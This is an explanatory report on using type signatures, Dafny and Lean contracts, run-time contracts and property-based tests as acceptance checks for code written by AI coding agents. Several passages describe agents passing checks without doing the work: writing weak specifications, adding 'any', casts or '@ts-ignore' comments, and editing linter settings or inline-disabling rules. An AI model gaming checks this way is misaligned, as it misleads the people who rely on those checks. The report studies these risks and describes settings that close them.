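# Types, Contracts and Formal Postconditions as Acceptance Criteria for Code Written by AI Agents

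## What it means to accept code by a machine check

An acceptance criterion is a condition that work must meet before the person who ordered it accepts it. For software, the usual criteria are tests, a colleague's review and a trial by the intended users. AI coding agents make all of these harder to apply. A coding agent is a program built around a large language model. It takes a request in ordinary language, edits files, runs commands, reads the output and continues with little supervision. Because it can produce code faster than anyone can review it, criteria that a computer can apply unaided are attractive.

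Types, assertions and postconditions differ in strength as acceptance criteria. A type signature states what kind of data a function takes and returns, and a type checker checks the code against it before the program runs. An assertion is a condition that the program checks on its actual data while it runs. A postcondition in a language such as Dafny, Verus or Lean is a condition on a function's result that a verifier tries to prove for every permitted input.

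Types, contracts and formal postconditions all rest on a distinction between what the person wants, the specification, the code, and the check that relates the code to the specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the same distinctions. It defines documentation as prose that describes the intended behaviour, and a specification as a representation of that intent in a formal language, made up of the function's name, its input and output types, and the conditions it must satisfy. The check takes only the code and the specification as inputs, so a pass is no evidence that the specification matches what the person wants.

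*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping every number that repeats. Either reading can be written as a valid postcondition, and a program that implements it will pass the check. If the user meant the other reading, the code is wrong even though it satisfies the postcondition. No tool can detect this error from the code and the postcondition alone. Lahiri points out that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

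### Preconditions, postconditions and Hoare triples

Formal methods for checking code are much older than AI agents. In 1949, Alan Turing proposed that a programmer should make definite assertions about a routine, each of which a checker could test separately and which together would imply that the whole routine is right (Apt and Olderog, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, 2019). Robert Floyd turned this into a formal method for flowcharts in 1967, and Tony Hoare extended it to ordinary program text in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*.

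Hoare's basic statement, now called a Hoare triple and written {P} C {Q}, means that if P is true before the program C starts, then Q is true when C finishes. P is the precondition, which the caller must meet, and Q is the postcondition.

Hoare's example divides x by y, both non-negative integers, by repeated subtraction. The program sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0, then subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q as long as y ≤ r. The precondition is "true", which places no further condition on the inputs. The postcondition is that x = r + y·q and r < y. For x = 7 and y = 2, the pair (r, q) runs through (7, 0), (5, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), and r + 2q equals 7 at every stage. The equation x = r + y·q is a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop. By Hoare's rule for loops, if an arbitrary pass preserves the invariant, then on exit the invariant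 still holds and the loop's test is false. Here, that means that for every x and y, x = r + y·q and r < y on exit, which is the postcondition.

If y = 0, the program subtracts zero for ever, yet the triple is still true, because it only concerns what holds if the program ends. This is partial correctness, which means that if C starts with P true and ends, Q holds. Total correctness also requires that C ends. Proving it for the division program requires a stronger precondition, y > 0, and a quantity, such as r, that shrinks with each pass and cannot fall below zero. Hoare acknowledged this limit and told readers to interpret his notation with the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates". The difference matters when accepting code, because under partial correctness a program that loops for ever satisfies every contract.

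He was just as careful about turning what a user wants into a specification. He wrote that his methods can establish that a program does what its user intends "if these intentions can be described rigorously" as assertions about the values of variables. Most of the difficulty is in describing them that way.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned these ideas into practical advice for programmers, and his language Eiffel has them built in. His analogy is a courier in Paris. The client hands over a parcel of no more than 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours but owes nothing if the parcel is over the limit. An Eiffel routine likewise has a `require` clause for its precondition and an `ensure` clause for its postcondition, in which the word `old` refers to a value at the start of the routine. A broken precondition means the caller has a bug,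 and a broken postcondition means the routine has one. A class can also have invariants, which all its routines must preserve. In a tree, for example, a node's left child must have that node as its parent. Preconditions, postconditions and invariants together make up the contract. Meyer adds that leaving out the `ensure` clause is equivalent to writing `ensure True`, which is the weakest possible postcondition because any state of the program satisfies it.

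### The full contract for sorting

Sorting a list of integers is a convenient example because nearly everyone agrees on what it means, and because the obvious contract is incomplete. Here is the complete one in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The first line is the signature of a function that takes a sequence of integers and returns another. The first `ensures` line requires the output to be in order, with no number placed before a smaller one. The second requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times (a multiset ignores order but counts copies). There is no `requires` line, because any list of integers can be sorted, including the empty one.

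A contract for a sorting function must require both that the output is in ascending order and that it contains the same elements as the input, including duplicates. If it required only the order, a function that always returns an empty list would pass. A function that returns its input unchanged would pass if only the elements had to match. Together the two conditions allow one output for each input, so [3, 1, 3] can only become [1, 3, 3]. They don't restrict the method, so insertion sort, Quicksort and far slower algorithms are all acceptable. If the person who asked for the function also wanted speed, the specification is missing that requirement.

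Foley and Hoare used the same two criteria in 1971 to prove Quicksort correct, and Apt and Olderog label them *Sorted* and *Perm* (for permutation). Quicksort rearranges an array in place, and the postcondition in a contract for an in-place sort needs `old` so that *Perm* compares the final array with the original. Without `old`, the clause compares the final array with itself, so it is true whatever the program does.

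### The loop an agent runs

Bursuc and colleagues describe a simple version of the loop in which an agent writes code to satisfy a contract. The model receives a file that contains the specification, with holes where the code and its proof belong, and fills the holes. A script then scans the completed file for known ways to bypass the verifier, such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, and the verifier runs on the file. If both checks pass, the loop stops and the task counts as solved. Otherwise, the error messages go into the next prompt and the model revises its answer. It can change the code as well as the proof. In their experiments, a model failed a task if it had not solved it within five attempts, or ten for the hardest set of tasks.

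Suppose the task is `Sort` and the agent writes an insertion sort. The verifier reports that it cannot establish the first `ensures` line, so the agent adds a loop invariant stating that the part of the list already handled is in order. The next error concerns the multiset, the agent adds an invariant for that too, and the file passes. The code may have been correct from the first draft and lacked only these invariants, because a verifier rejects whatever it cannot prove. Every error message comes from the contract or from something the verifier needs to prove it, so only the prose request, if the agent has it, can lead the agent to implement behaviour that the contract leaves out.

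Commercial agents run much the same loop with whatever check the user supplies. In the documentation for its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI advises users to include a "Done when" item in the prompt, such as tests passing. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a goal for long-running work as a "completion contract" with a measurable outcome. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Best practices* offers several ways to use a check. The strictest is a Stop hook, a script that runs the check when the agent is about to finish and blocks it from finishing until the check passes. However, after eight consecutive blocks, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn. An agent can therefore stop without having passed the check, so the user has to look at the check's result.

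A pass counts as "done" because an unattended loop needs a stopping rule, and the check is the one signal in the loop that does not depend on the model's opinion of its own work. The check is also easy to repeat. Lahiri argues that, as developers accept generated code with little or no review, formal specifications become the only safeguard that scales. If he is right, mistakes in specifications do more harm, because no reviewer is left to catch the bugs they let through.

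### Who writes the specification

In the simplest arrangement, a person writes the contract and the agent writes the code and the proof. Few people who delegate coding want to write Dafny, though, so models increasingly write the specification as well. In *OSFoundry* (2026), a system for building operating systems with agents, a specification agent reads the existing code, asks the developer to settle whatever the request leaves open, and writes a plan and a specification for an implementation agent.

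*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) starts with existing code. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together wrote the missing contracts, invariants and proof hints for 110 Dafny programs, and 98.2% of the programs verified within eight rounds of repair. A contract derived from code alone would describe whatever the code does, including its bugs, but these models also had comments stating each program's purpose, and the contracts had to be strong enough to imply the results of test cases.

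If one model writes both the contract and the code, it can satisfy the verifier by writing the same thing twice. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, prevents this by requiring the model to prove its code against a specification that people have checked, even when the model also generates its own.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested the effect of having separate models write the specification and the code. One model turned the numeric eligibility criteria of a clinical trial (age limits, laboratory values) into a Dafny predicate. Another read the same text and wrote a method whose result had to equal that predicate, but it was shown only the predicate's parameters, not its thresholds. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the method verified for 59.3% of 91 documents. In 26.4% the two readings contradicted each other, and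 in the rest one model had missed criteria that the other found. When both roles instead received the same ready-made list of extracted facts, 50 of 52 documents verified at the first attempt, because the models had almost nothing left to disagree about. The study is small and used modest models, and some of the disagreement probably comes from the prompts, since one asked for a literal reading and the other for an interpretive one. Still, successful verification is evidence that two models share a reading only if each worked from the source independently, and even a shared reading can be wrong.

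### Too weak and too strong

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats a specification as the set of programs it accepts. The specification is too weak if that set includes a program that doesn't do what the person wanted, and too strong if it leaves out one that does.

A specification can be too strong and too weak at once. Suppose the sorting contract required the output to be in strictly increasing order and every element of the output to occur in the input. For the input [2, 2], it would reject the right answer, [2, 2], and accept the empty list. Excessive strength is easier to notice, because correct code eventually fails and someone investigates. When a contract is too weak, wrong code can pass, and the agent's loop stops with nothing to prompt an investigation.

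Tightening a precondition makes a specification easier to satisfy, the opposite of tightening a postcondition, because the code has to handle fewer inputs. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a function that removes the element at index k from an array, where k must be less than the array's size. Tightening the precondition to k < size − 1 makes the specification too weak, because a program that mishandles the last element now passes. Loosening it to k < size + 1 makes the specification too strong, because the program must also handle k = size, where there is no element to remove.

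Researchers usually discuss these faults under the names "sound" and "complete", and here a reader has to be careful, because they use the words in conflicting senses:

| Source | Applied to | "Sound" means | "Complete" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lahiri | a specification | does not reject correct programs (not too strong) | rejects incorrect programs (not too weak) |
| Ye and colleagues | a specification | accepts only correct programs (not too weak) | accepts all correct programs (not too strong) |
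| Apt and Olderog | a proof system | every triple it proves is true | roughly, it can prove every true triple, given all true facts about the data |

*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) further divides "complete" into two meanings. A contract is "bug complete" if it catches a given set of bug-triggering inputs, and "verification complete" if a software verifier can use it to expose every faulty variant of the program. Models score better on bug completeness than on verification completeness. A percentage of "sound" specifications therefore means little without the definition used, so the rest of this report uses the safer terms "too weak" and "too strong".

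## Type signatures as acceptance criteria

Programmers in languages such as TypeScript, Rust and Haskell already write a type signature for most functions, so types take less extra work than any other specification. In TypeScript, `largest_divisor(n: number): number` means that whenever a caller passes in a number and the function returns, the result is a number. The compiler checks this for every path through the code, including paths that no test exercises.

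*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that type checking catches. The model DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a `largest_divisor` function that tries each number from n − 1 downwards and returns the first that divides n. If n is negative, the loop never starts and the function ends without returning anything, so the compiler rejects the code. Adding `return 1` after the loop fixes the error, but the compiler would also have accepted `return 7`.

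A type can also be the only acceptance check. In *LACUNA* (2026), a running program requests code from a model and declares the type the result must have. In one example, the code must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as an integer. The model's code would subtract the 50 but return a sentence instead of an integer. The compiler rejects the whole snippet before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. The check covers only the type, so a snippet that subtracted 5 and returned 95 would have passed.

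### The sorting signature, from plain to dependent types

How much a type establishes depends on how much the type language can express. The plain signature for sorting, in TypeScript, is:

```
function sort(a: number[]): number[]
```

If a function's type signature requires it to return a list of numbers, a type checker will reject an implementation that returns only the largest number but accept one that returns [1, 2, 3] for every input.

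A generic signature replaces the element type with a variable that can stand for any type. In Haskell:

```
sort :: (a -> a -> Bool) -> [a] -> [a]
```

The first argument is a comparison, which the caller supplies because the function has no way to order elements of an unknown type. This signature rejects the function that always returns [1, 2, 3], because the same code must also work on a list of names. It still accepts a function that returns its input unchanged.

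Refinement types attach a condition to an ordinary type. Liquid Haskell, a checker for Haskell programs, writes the type of positive integers as `{v:Int | v > 0}`. The tutorial *Sortedness & Abstract Refinements* uses such a condition to define a list that must be in order:

```
data IncList a = Emp | (:<) { hd :: a, tl :: IncList {v:a | hd <= v} }
sort :: Ord a => [a] -> IncList a
```

An `IncList` is either empty (`Emp`) or a head followed by a tail in which every element is at least as large as the head. The tail is itself an `IncList`, so the whole list is in order. `Ord a` limits the elements to types that have an ordering. *24 days of Hackage, 2015* (2015), a series of posts on Haskell libraries, explains that Liquid Haskell turns these conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides such formulas automatically. A function that copies its input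 unchanged now fails the check, but one that always returns `Emp` passes. If the signature is for integers rather than a generic type, a function that always returns [1, 2, 3] passes again too. Tweag (2018), a software company, uses that example to argue that the type of a sorting function must also guarantee that the output is a permutation of the input.

Partial fixes still accept wrong outputs. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input rejects the empty list but accepts a list that repeats the smallest element. Also requiring the same set of elements rejects that list for most inputs, but [3, 1, 3] can still become [1, 1, 3], which is in order and has the same length and set of elements as the input.

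Dependent types can mention the function's own arguments and state any mathematical condition on them. In Lean, the return type can hold the full contract:

```
def sort (l : List Int) :
  { r : List Int // r.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ r.Perm l }
```

A function of this type must return a list `r` and a proof that `r` is in order and is a permutation of `l`, and Lean checks that proof. The output [1, 1, 3] fails because it is not a permutation of [3, 1, 3]. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, also defines a sorted list using `Pairwise`. LeanSearch's *Sorting algorithms on lists* shows that the library includes a correctness proof for insertion sort.

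Refinement and dependent types differ partly in how much work they require from the programmer or agent. Liquid Haskell's refinement types can refer to a function's arguments, as Lean's dependent types can, but they are limited to conditions that a solver can check automatically. Lean has no such limit, but the programmer or agent has to supply the proof.

### Counting the functions a signature admits

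One way to measure a signature's precision is to count the functions that satisfy it. Programs that compute the same function count once. The count includes only total functions, which return a result for every input, because a type, as with partial correctness, does not constrain a program that never returns. In TypeScript, for example, a function that only throws an error satisfies any return type.

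If type A has m values and type B has k, there are kᵐ total functions from A to B. There are 2² = 4 from Bool to Bool: the identity, negation, "always true" and "always false". If someone wants negation, three wrong functions also match the signature. From one byte to another there are 256²⁵⁶ functions, a number with 617 digits.

Generic types can reduce the number of possible implementations to one, because code that works for every type can do very little with its argument. Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, used this principle, called parametricity, to derive a theorem about a function from its generic type alone, without seeing its definition. For example, a function from lists of any type to lists of the same type has no operations it can apply to the elements, so it can only rearrange, drop or repeat them according to their positions. Making the same change to every element must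 therefore give the same result whether it happens before or after the function is applied.

Reversing a list has this property. Reversing ['a', 'b', 'c'] and then replacing each letter with its character code gives [99, 98, 97], and so does replacing the letters first. Removing the odd numbers from a list does not have the property. For [1, 2, 3], removing the odd numbers and then adding 1 gives [3], but adding 1 first gives [2, 3, 4], which becomes [2, 4]. The result depends on the values in the list, so the function cannot have the generic type.

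The same theorem shows why a function f of type a → a must be the identity. It implies that f(g(x)) = g(f(x)) for every function g. If g always returns a fixed value c, the left side is f(c) and the right side is c, so f(c) = c. This holds for any c.

Infinitely many functions fit a generic list-to-list type, including ones that always return the empty list, return the third element twice, or reverse the list. A length-indexed vector type, written `Vector a n → Vector a n` in Lean's style, requires the output to have the same length as the input, so a function can return the empty list only when the input is empty. Each of the n output positions must hold one of the n input elements, which leaves nⁿ possibilities for inputs of length n, or 27 for three elements. ATS, a language with types of this kind, has a mergesort whose type guarantees that the output is as long as the input.

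None of those 27 functions sorts, because sorting needs a comparison and this type doesn't provide one. A small count is useful only if it includes the function you want. Adding a comparison to the signature allows sorting, but it also allows other functions. Wadler points out that `sort` has the same generic type as `nub`, which removes adjacent duplicates.

These arguments apply fully only to the small idealised language in which Wadler states them. He notes that unrestricted recursion weakens the theorems and that an equality test for all types breaks them. TypeScript is even further from that idealised language because its programs can inspect a value's type at run time. For example, `xs.filter(x => typeof x !== "number")` fits a generic list-to-list signature but silently drops all the numbers. A generic type in TypeScript therefore excludes fewer wrong programs than the same type in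 Haskell.

### Moving a condition from the contract into the type

Full dependent types are rare in everyday code, but programmers can often choose a data type that has no way to represent a bad value. Functional programmers call this making illegal states unrepresentable. A non-empty list is the standard example, and TypeScript can define one as a first element followed by any number of others:

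```
type NonEmpty<T> = [T, ...T[]]
function readRecipients(file: string): NonEmpty<string>
```

If the function returns `string[]`, the requirement that it find at least one recipient has to be a postcondition. The return type `NonEmpty<string>` puts that requirement in the signature, so `return []` doesn't compile and the agent has to decide what else to do when the file is empty. As a parameter type, `NonEmpty` replaces a precondition, so a function that picks the largest element of a list never receives an empty one.

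The technique requires another type for each new condition, such as a list having at least three elements, which is a large part of the case for refinement types. But it suits conditions that recur throughout a program. The position paper *Position* (2025) describes a prototype that runs alongside a coding agent and looks for places where the code uses free text to record a state, such as the status of an order. The prototype proposes a union type that lists the allowed values, such as `'pending' | 'paid' | 'shipped'`. A misspelt status then causes a compile error, and with one extra line in the code that handles statuses, so does a status the agent forgot to handle.

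### Type-constrained generation

Type checking normally happens after an agent has written its code, but Mündler and colleagues apply it during the writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a probability distribution. After each choice, their method checks whether the program so far, including the new token, can still be completed into a well-typed program. If it can't, the method sets that token's probability to zero and the model draws again.

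An ordinary type checker cannot answer that question because it works only on complete programs. The method instead tracks which variables exist, their types and the type required at the current position, then searches for operations that produce the required type from an available one. In one example, CodeLlama 34B has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires a string. Without the method, the model continues with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The search finds that `.toString()` turns a number into a string, so the method allows that continuation, and the model generates it.

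The experiments used six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters and TypeScript versions of two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval (159 tasks) and MBPP (384). Type errors made up 94% of the compile errors, and syntax errors made up the other 6%. When the models wrote functions from a description or translated them from Python, the constraint cut compile errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Some errors remained because the constraint sometimes forced a model away from the code it would otherwise have written, and the model then generated needless output until it ran out of time.

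Correctness improved much less. The share of programs that passed the tasks' unit tests rose by a relative 3.5% when the models wrote from a description and 37% when they repaired code that had failed to compile. The larger gain is unsurprising because all the programs to be repaired started with the kind of failure the method addresses. The method also increased running time by 39% to 52%. Today's agents use far stronger models, which probably make fewer type errors on tasks this small, and an agent that can run the compiler gets the same information a little later. The method also needs the model's full token probabilities, which commercial services did not expose when Mündler and colleagues wrote.

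### Ways around the type checker, and the settings that close them

Most practical type systems let programmers override them. In TypeScript, a value of type `any` can go anywhere, and the compiler stops checking what the code does with it. A cast such as `x as Invoice` makes the compiler treat `x` as an invoice, `x!` makes it treat `x` as not missing, and a `@ts-ignore` comment hides any errors on the next line. An agent trying to make code compile without errors can use any of these.

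*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compares 545 pull requests by five coding agents with 269 by people, all involving TypeScript types. The agents added `any`, which turns off type checking, an average of 2.16 times per pull request, nine times the human rate of 0.24. They also used more casts and non-null assertions. Among the agents, Cursor added about 2.5 `any`s for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

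A minority of pull requests with a great many `any`s probably accounts for much of the average behind the ninefold figure. The standardised effect size is only 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about six `any`s per pull request. The counts are also per pull request, not per line of code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) compared agents with one another on general code quality and found that most of the differences disappeared after adjusting for the amount of code changed. The size of the changes may also explain some of the difference here, because the agents' pull requests contained about twice as many kinds of advanced type feature, including harmless ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put compiling ahead of type safety, but the counts don't distinguish an `any` that silences an error from one written out of habit.

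They also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the people's, and worry that reviewers are letting type problems through. However, projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of the people's, so nearly three quarters of the people's had no decision. Of the pull requests that did have one, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the people's.

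Whatever the motive, a project can configure its tools to refuse most of these shortcuts. Some of the settings belong to the TypeScript compiler, and more of them to ESLint, a linter (a program that scans code for forbidden patterns), through its add-on typescript-eslint:

| Way around the checker | Setting that rejects it |
|---|---|
| Omitting a type, so the compiler falls back on `any` | `noImplicitAny` (compiler) |
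| Writing `any` | `no-explicit-any` |
| Using an `any` that came from elsewhere | the `no-unsafe-*` rules |
| `@ts-ignore`, `@ts-nocheck` | `ban-comment` |
| `@ts-expect-error` without a reason | `ban-comment` |
| `x!` | `no-non-null-assertion` |
| Casting to a narrower type | `no-unsafe-type-assertion` |
| A comment that switches off all linter rules | `no-unlimited-disable` |

typescript-eslint's *Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript* explains that the compiler option `noImplicitAny` is not enough, because it only catches an `any` that the compiler infers where a type is missing. Some built-in functions also return `any`, including `JSON.parse`, which converts text into data. A `sort` function whose entire body is `return JSON.parse("7")` therefore compiles under `noImplicitAny`, but returns the number 7 instead of the list in its signature. The `no-unsafe-*` rules catch this, and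 the `recommendedTypeChecked` preset turns them on along with `no-explicit-any`. For data of unknown shape, typescript-eslint's *no-explicit-any* recommends the type `unknown`, which forces the code to check a value before using it.

An agent can still easily suppress a type error, because the `ban-ts-comment` rule accepts `@ts-expect-error` with an explanation as short as three characters. An agent that can edit files can also change the linter's configuration or add a comment that disables a single rule. The final check should therefore use a configuration the agent cannot write to, and run ESLint with `--no-inline-config` so that it ignores disabling comments.

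A total ban on suppressions would also block legitimate ones. *AgenticTyper* (2026), a system that adds types to old JavaScript projects, has its agents insert `@ts-expect-error` where they cannot remove an error without changing what the program does, and mark the likely bugs for a person to review. For Python, thai-lint's *lazy-ignores linter* rejects only suppressions that the file's header does not justify. Its error message states that a human must approve each header entry, but the linter can check only that the entry exists, and an agent could have written it.

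### Many well-typed answers, one right one

Even with every escape hatch closed, an ordinary type leaves most of the task unspecified. In experiments by Mündler and colleagues, the strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B, wrote 636 programs for HumanEval under the type constraint. Two failed to compile and about 116 failed the unit tests, so nearly all of the wrong programs were well typed.

Human programmers make the same kind of error. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026) sorts 633 bugs from 16 TypeScript projects into eleven categories. One category is logic errors unrelated to types, such as a loop that stops one step early or a condition that tests the wrong thing. In each case the function returns a value of the right type, but the value is wrong.

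Both readings of Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list have the type `number[]` to `number[]`, as do sorting the list and returning it unchanged. A specification that picks out one of these behaviors has to relate the output values to the input values. TypeScript's types cannot express that relation, but a few lines of ordinary code can test it each time the function runs.

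## Contracts checked at run time and property-based tests

A run-time contract is a function's precondition and postcondition written as ordinary code, which the program evaluates on every call. In Python, the library icontract attaches these conditions through decorators, lines above a function that wrap extra steps around it. In the notation of icontract's *Usage*, the full sorting contract looks like this:

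```
from collections import Counter
from icontract import ensure, snapshot

@snapshot(lambda xs: xs[:])
@ensure(lambda result: all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:])))
@ensure(lambda OLD, result: Counter(result) == Counter(OLD.xs))
def sort(xs: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    ...
```

The two `ensure` lines state the same conditions as the Dafny contract. The first compares each element of the result with the next, and the second compares how often each number occurs before and after.

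### What happens during a checked call

When a program calls a function that has a contract, icontract does the following:

1. It evaluates each precondition (written `require`) on the arguments. If one is false, it raises an error and the function never runs.
2. It saves any values from before the call that the postconditions need, here a copy of `xs`.
3. It runs the function.
4. It evaluates each postcondition on the result, the arguments and the saved values, and raises an error if one is false.
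5. If every condition holds, the caller receives the result.

As in Meyer's Eiffel, a failed precondition indicates a bug in the caller, and a failed postcondition indicates a bug in the function, provided the contract itself is right. `sort` has no precondition, so only the function can break its contract.

`OLD.xs` works like Eiffel's `old`. The contract needs it because a Python function can change the list it receives. If the second condition used `xs` instead, a function that emptied the caller's list and returned it would pass.

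The error message contains the failed condition and the values involved. In one of icontract's examples, a function should append a single value to a list but also appends 1984. The message shows the list before the call ([1, 2]), the value to append (3) and the list afterwards ([1, 2, 3, 1984]). That is usually enough for an agent to find the faulty line. icontract evaluates the condition a second time to produce the message, so a condition must not change any data.

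A function can also avoid its postcondition by throwing an exception. *Contract Programming Overview*, part of the documentation for the C++ library Boost.Contract, defines postconditions as conditions expected to hold when a function exits without throwing an exception. By that definition, a `sort` that always throws never breaks its contract, just as a program that loops for ever satisfies any contract under partial correctness. An acceptance check therefore has to treat an unexpected exception as a failure, which test runners do by default.

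### What the checks cost and which calls they cover

Checking `sort` takes one copy of the list, one pass to compare neighbours and two passes to count elements. That work grows in proportion to the list's length, more slowly than the work of sorting. Other contracts take far more work to check than the function takes to run. Binary search finds a number in an ordered list of a million elements with about 20 comparisons, but confirming the precondition that the list is in order takes 999,999.

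For this reason, icontract lets programmers mark a contract as slow, so that it runs only if someone sets the environment variable `ICONTRACT_SLOW`. Running Python with the `-O` option turns off all contracts that keep the default setting, and `enabled=False` turns off a single one. A test run with the contracts off looks the same as a run in which they all held. As with the type checker's settings, the final check should use a command and a copy of the contracts that the agent cannot edit.

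A more serious limitation is that a run-time contract checks only the calls that happen. Suppose an agent implements `sort` as `sorted(set(xs))`, which drops repeated numbers. Every call with distinct numbers satisfies the contract, and the bug stays hidden until someone passes a list such as [3, 1, 3]. If the contract is still enabled in production, it at least stops the wrong list from going any further. But when someone is deciding whether to accept the code, the contract can reveal only the bugs triggered by inputs already tried.

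### Assertions inside a function

Contracts check a function at its start and end. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) studies assertions that models place between those points. Its example is a function that merges overlapping intervals. The function should first sort the intervals by start point, but a buggy version sorts them by end point, so it merges [10, 20] and [1, 100] into [10, 100] instead of [1, 100]. An assertion that the start points are in order fails immediately after the faulty line, whereas a postcondition would reveal only that the final answer is wrong.

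A model asked for an assertion in a function that merges overlapping intervals might write `assert len(intervals) >= 0`. No list has a negative length, so the assertion holds whether or not the code is correct. A model can also write an assertion that is too strict. For example, if it asserts before the merge that no intervals overlap, the assertion fails on correct code.

Le-Anh and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They had three Qwen2.5-Coder models insert assertions into correct solutions to programming-contest problems, then ran the assertions on those solutions and on mutants (copies of a correct program with one deliberate fault). About 90% of the assertions from the largest model (32 billion parameters) were valid code. They held in 63% of the correct runs that reached them, and they caught only 26% of the mutants whose fault came before the assertion. Across the three models,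 39% of assertions caught at least one mutant.

The researchers then trained the models on assertions that held in every correct run and caught at least 90% of the relevant mutants. The share of assertions that caught at least one mutant rose to 83%. The largest model's assertions caught 68% of mutants but held in only 81% of correct runs, so they still raised many false alarms. Better assertions helped only slightly with repairs, raising the share of buggy programs that the largest model fixed at its first attempt from 26.1% to 28.3%. Today's agents run on much stronger models and probably write fewer empty assertions, but an assertion that never fails still looks like a successful check.

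### Property-based testing

A property-based test generates the inputs that a run-time contract lacks. The method began with QuickCheck, a Haskell library that Koen Claessen and John Hughes presented in 2000. As Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recount in *Spec-Driven PBT*, the programmer states a property and QuickCheck tries it on random inputs, so nobody has to choose the test cases by hand. The library Hypothesis later made the method available in Python. A Hypothesis test for the function above can be very short:

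```
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    sort(xs)
```

The generator in the `@given` line produces lists of integers, including the empty list and lists with negative or repeated numbers. The test body needs no assertion because `sort` already has a contract, and a broken contract raises an error that fails the test. Without a contract, the test would have to assert the property.

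Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe such a test as an approximation of the statement

∀x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

that is, for every input x that meets the precondition, the property P holds between x and the function's output. The test samples some values of x, 100 by default in Hypothesis, and checks P on each.

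When an input fails, Hypothesis shrinks it to a smaller one that still fails. Suppose the version of `sort` that drops duplicates fails on [417, −3, 88, −3, 12]. Hypothesis tries removing elements and keeps each removal that leaves the test failing, which reduces the list to [−3, −3]. It then tries simpler numbers and arrives at [0, 0]. That counterexample makes it fairly obvious that the function mishandles repeated numbers.

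Generated inputs also have to satisfy the precondition, or the test will fail on inputs that the function isn't required to handle. Discarding invalid inputs is simple but can be wasteful. Only one in 120 random orderings of five different numbers is ascending, so a test of binary search would discard nearly every list of that length. It is better to sort each generated list before passing it to the function. Discarding can also hide bugs. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of the database PostgreSQL that skips any query the server rejects, so it cannot detect when the server wrongly rejects a valid query.

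Property-based tests seem to catch more faults than ordinary tests. Shukla and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 40 Python projects by Savitha Ravi and Michael Coblenz, which found that one property-based test catches about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. But the faults a test catches depend on the property it checks. A test that checks only whether a sorted list is in order misses dropped elements, as does a contract that checks only the order.

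### Common forms of property

A complete contract like the one for sorting is often hard to write, so testers usually look for a partial property of a familiar kind. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, list several in the instructions for a testing agent. Naziri and colleagues later ran that agent on ten programs, including the machine-learning library PyTorch and the compiler Clang, and had a model classify a sample of 500 of its tests by their main check. Four forms made up about 92% of the tests:

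| Form | Example | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: the output meets a stated condition | Samples from the Wald distribution, which has only positive values, are never negative | 47.5% |
| Relation between two runs | A job scheduled `@weekly` runs at the same times as one scheduled `0 0 * * 0` | 21.3% |
| Comparison with a reference | A fast function returns the same result as a slow, simple one | 19.3% |
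| Round trip: an operation and its inverse restore the input | Decoding an encoded message gives back the message | 3.5% |

Most of the remaining tests checked that the program rejects invalid input.

A comparison with a reference is the most precise of these, because only the reference's output passes on each input. It suits an agent that is speeding up existing code, since the old version can be the reference. Otherwise, someone has to write one. For cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, the agent wrote a 92-line Python version of the rules in the manual and found that a schedule for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, also listed a run on Monday. A reference written by a model is useful only if it follows the rules correctly, and the comparison will miss any misreading that the code shares.

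Checking a relation between two runs is useful when nobody knows the right answer for any single input. For example, a test can compare two runs of a chatbot to check that its reply doesn't depend on which other requests the server is handling, even though the reply has no single correct wording. Round-trip properties, such as requiring that decoding an encoded value returns the original, are easy to state, but a pair of functions that both return their input unchanged also passes.

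Some behaviour is hard to test because the program doesn't show it directly. The manual for cronie specifies which lines of a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't print how it has read a line. The agent tested this using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. Its test writes 1,000 settings followed by the line being tested, and cronie reports an error only if it reads that line as another setting.

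### The chance of finding a fault

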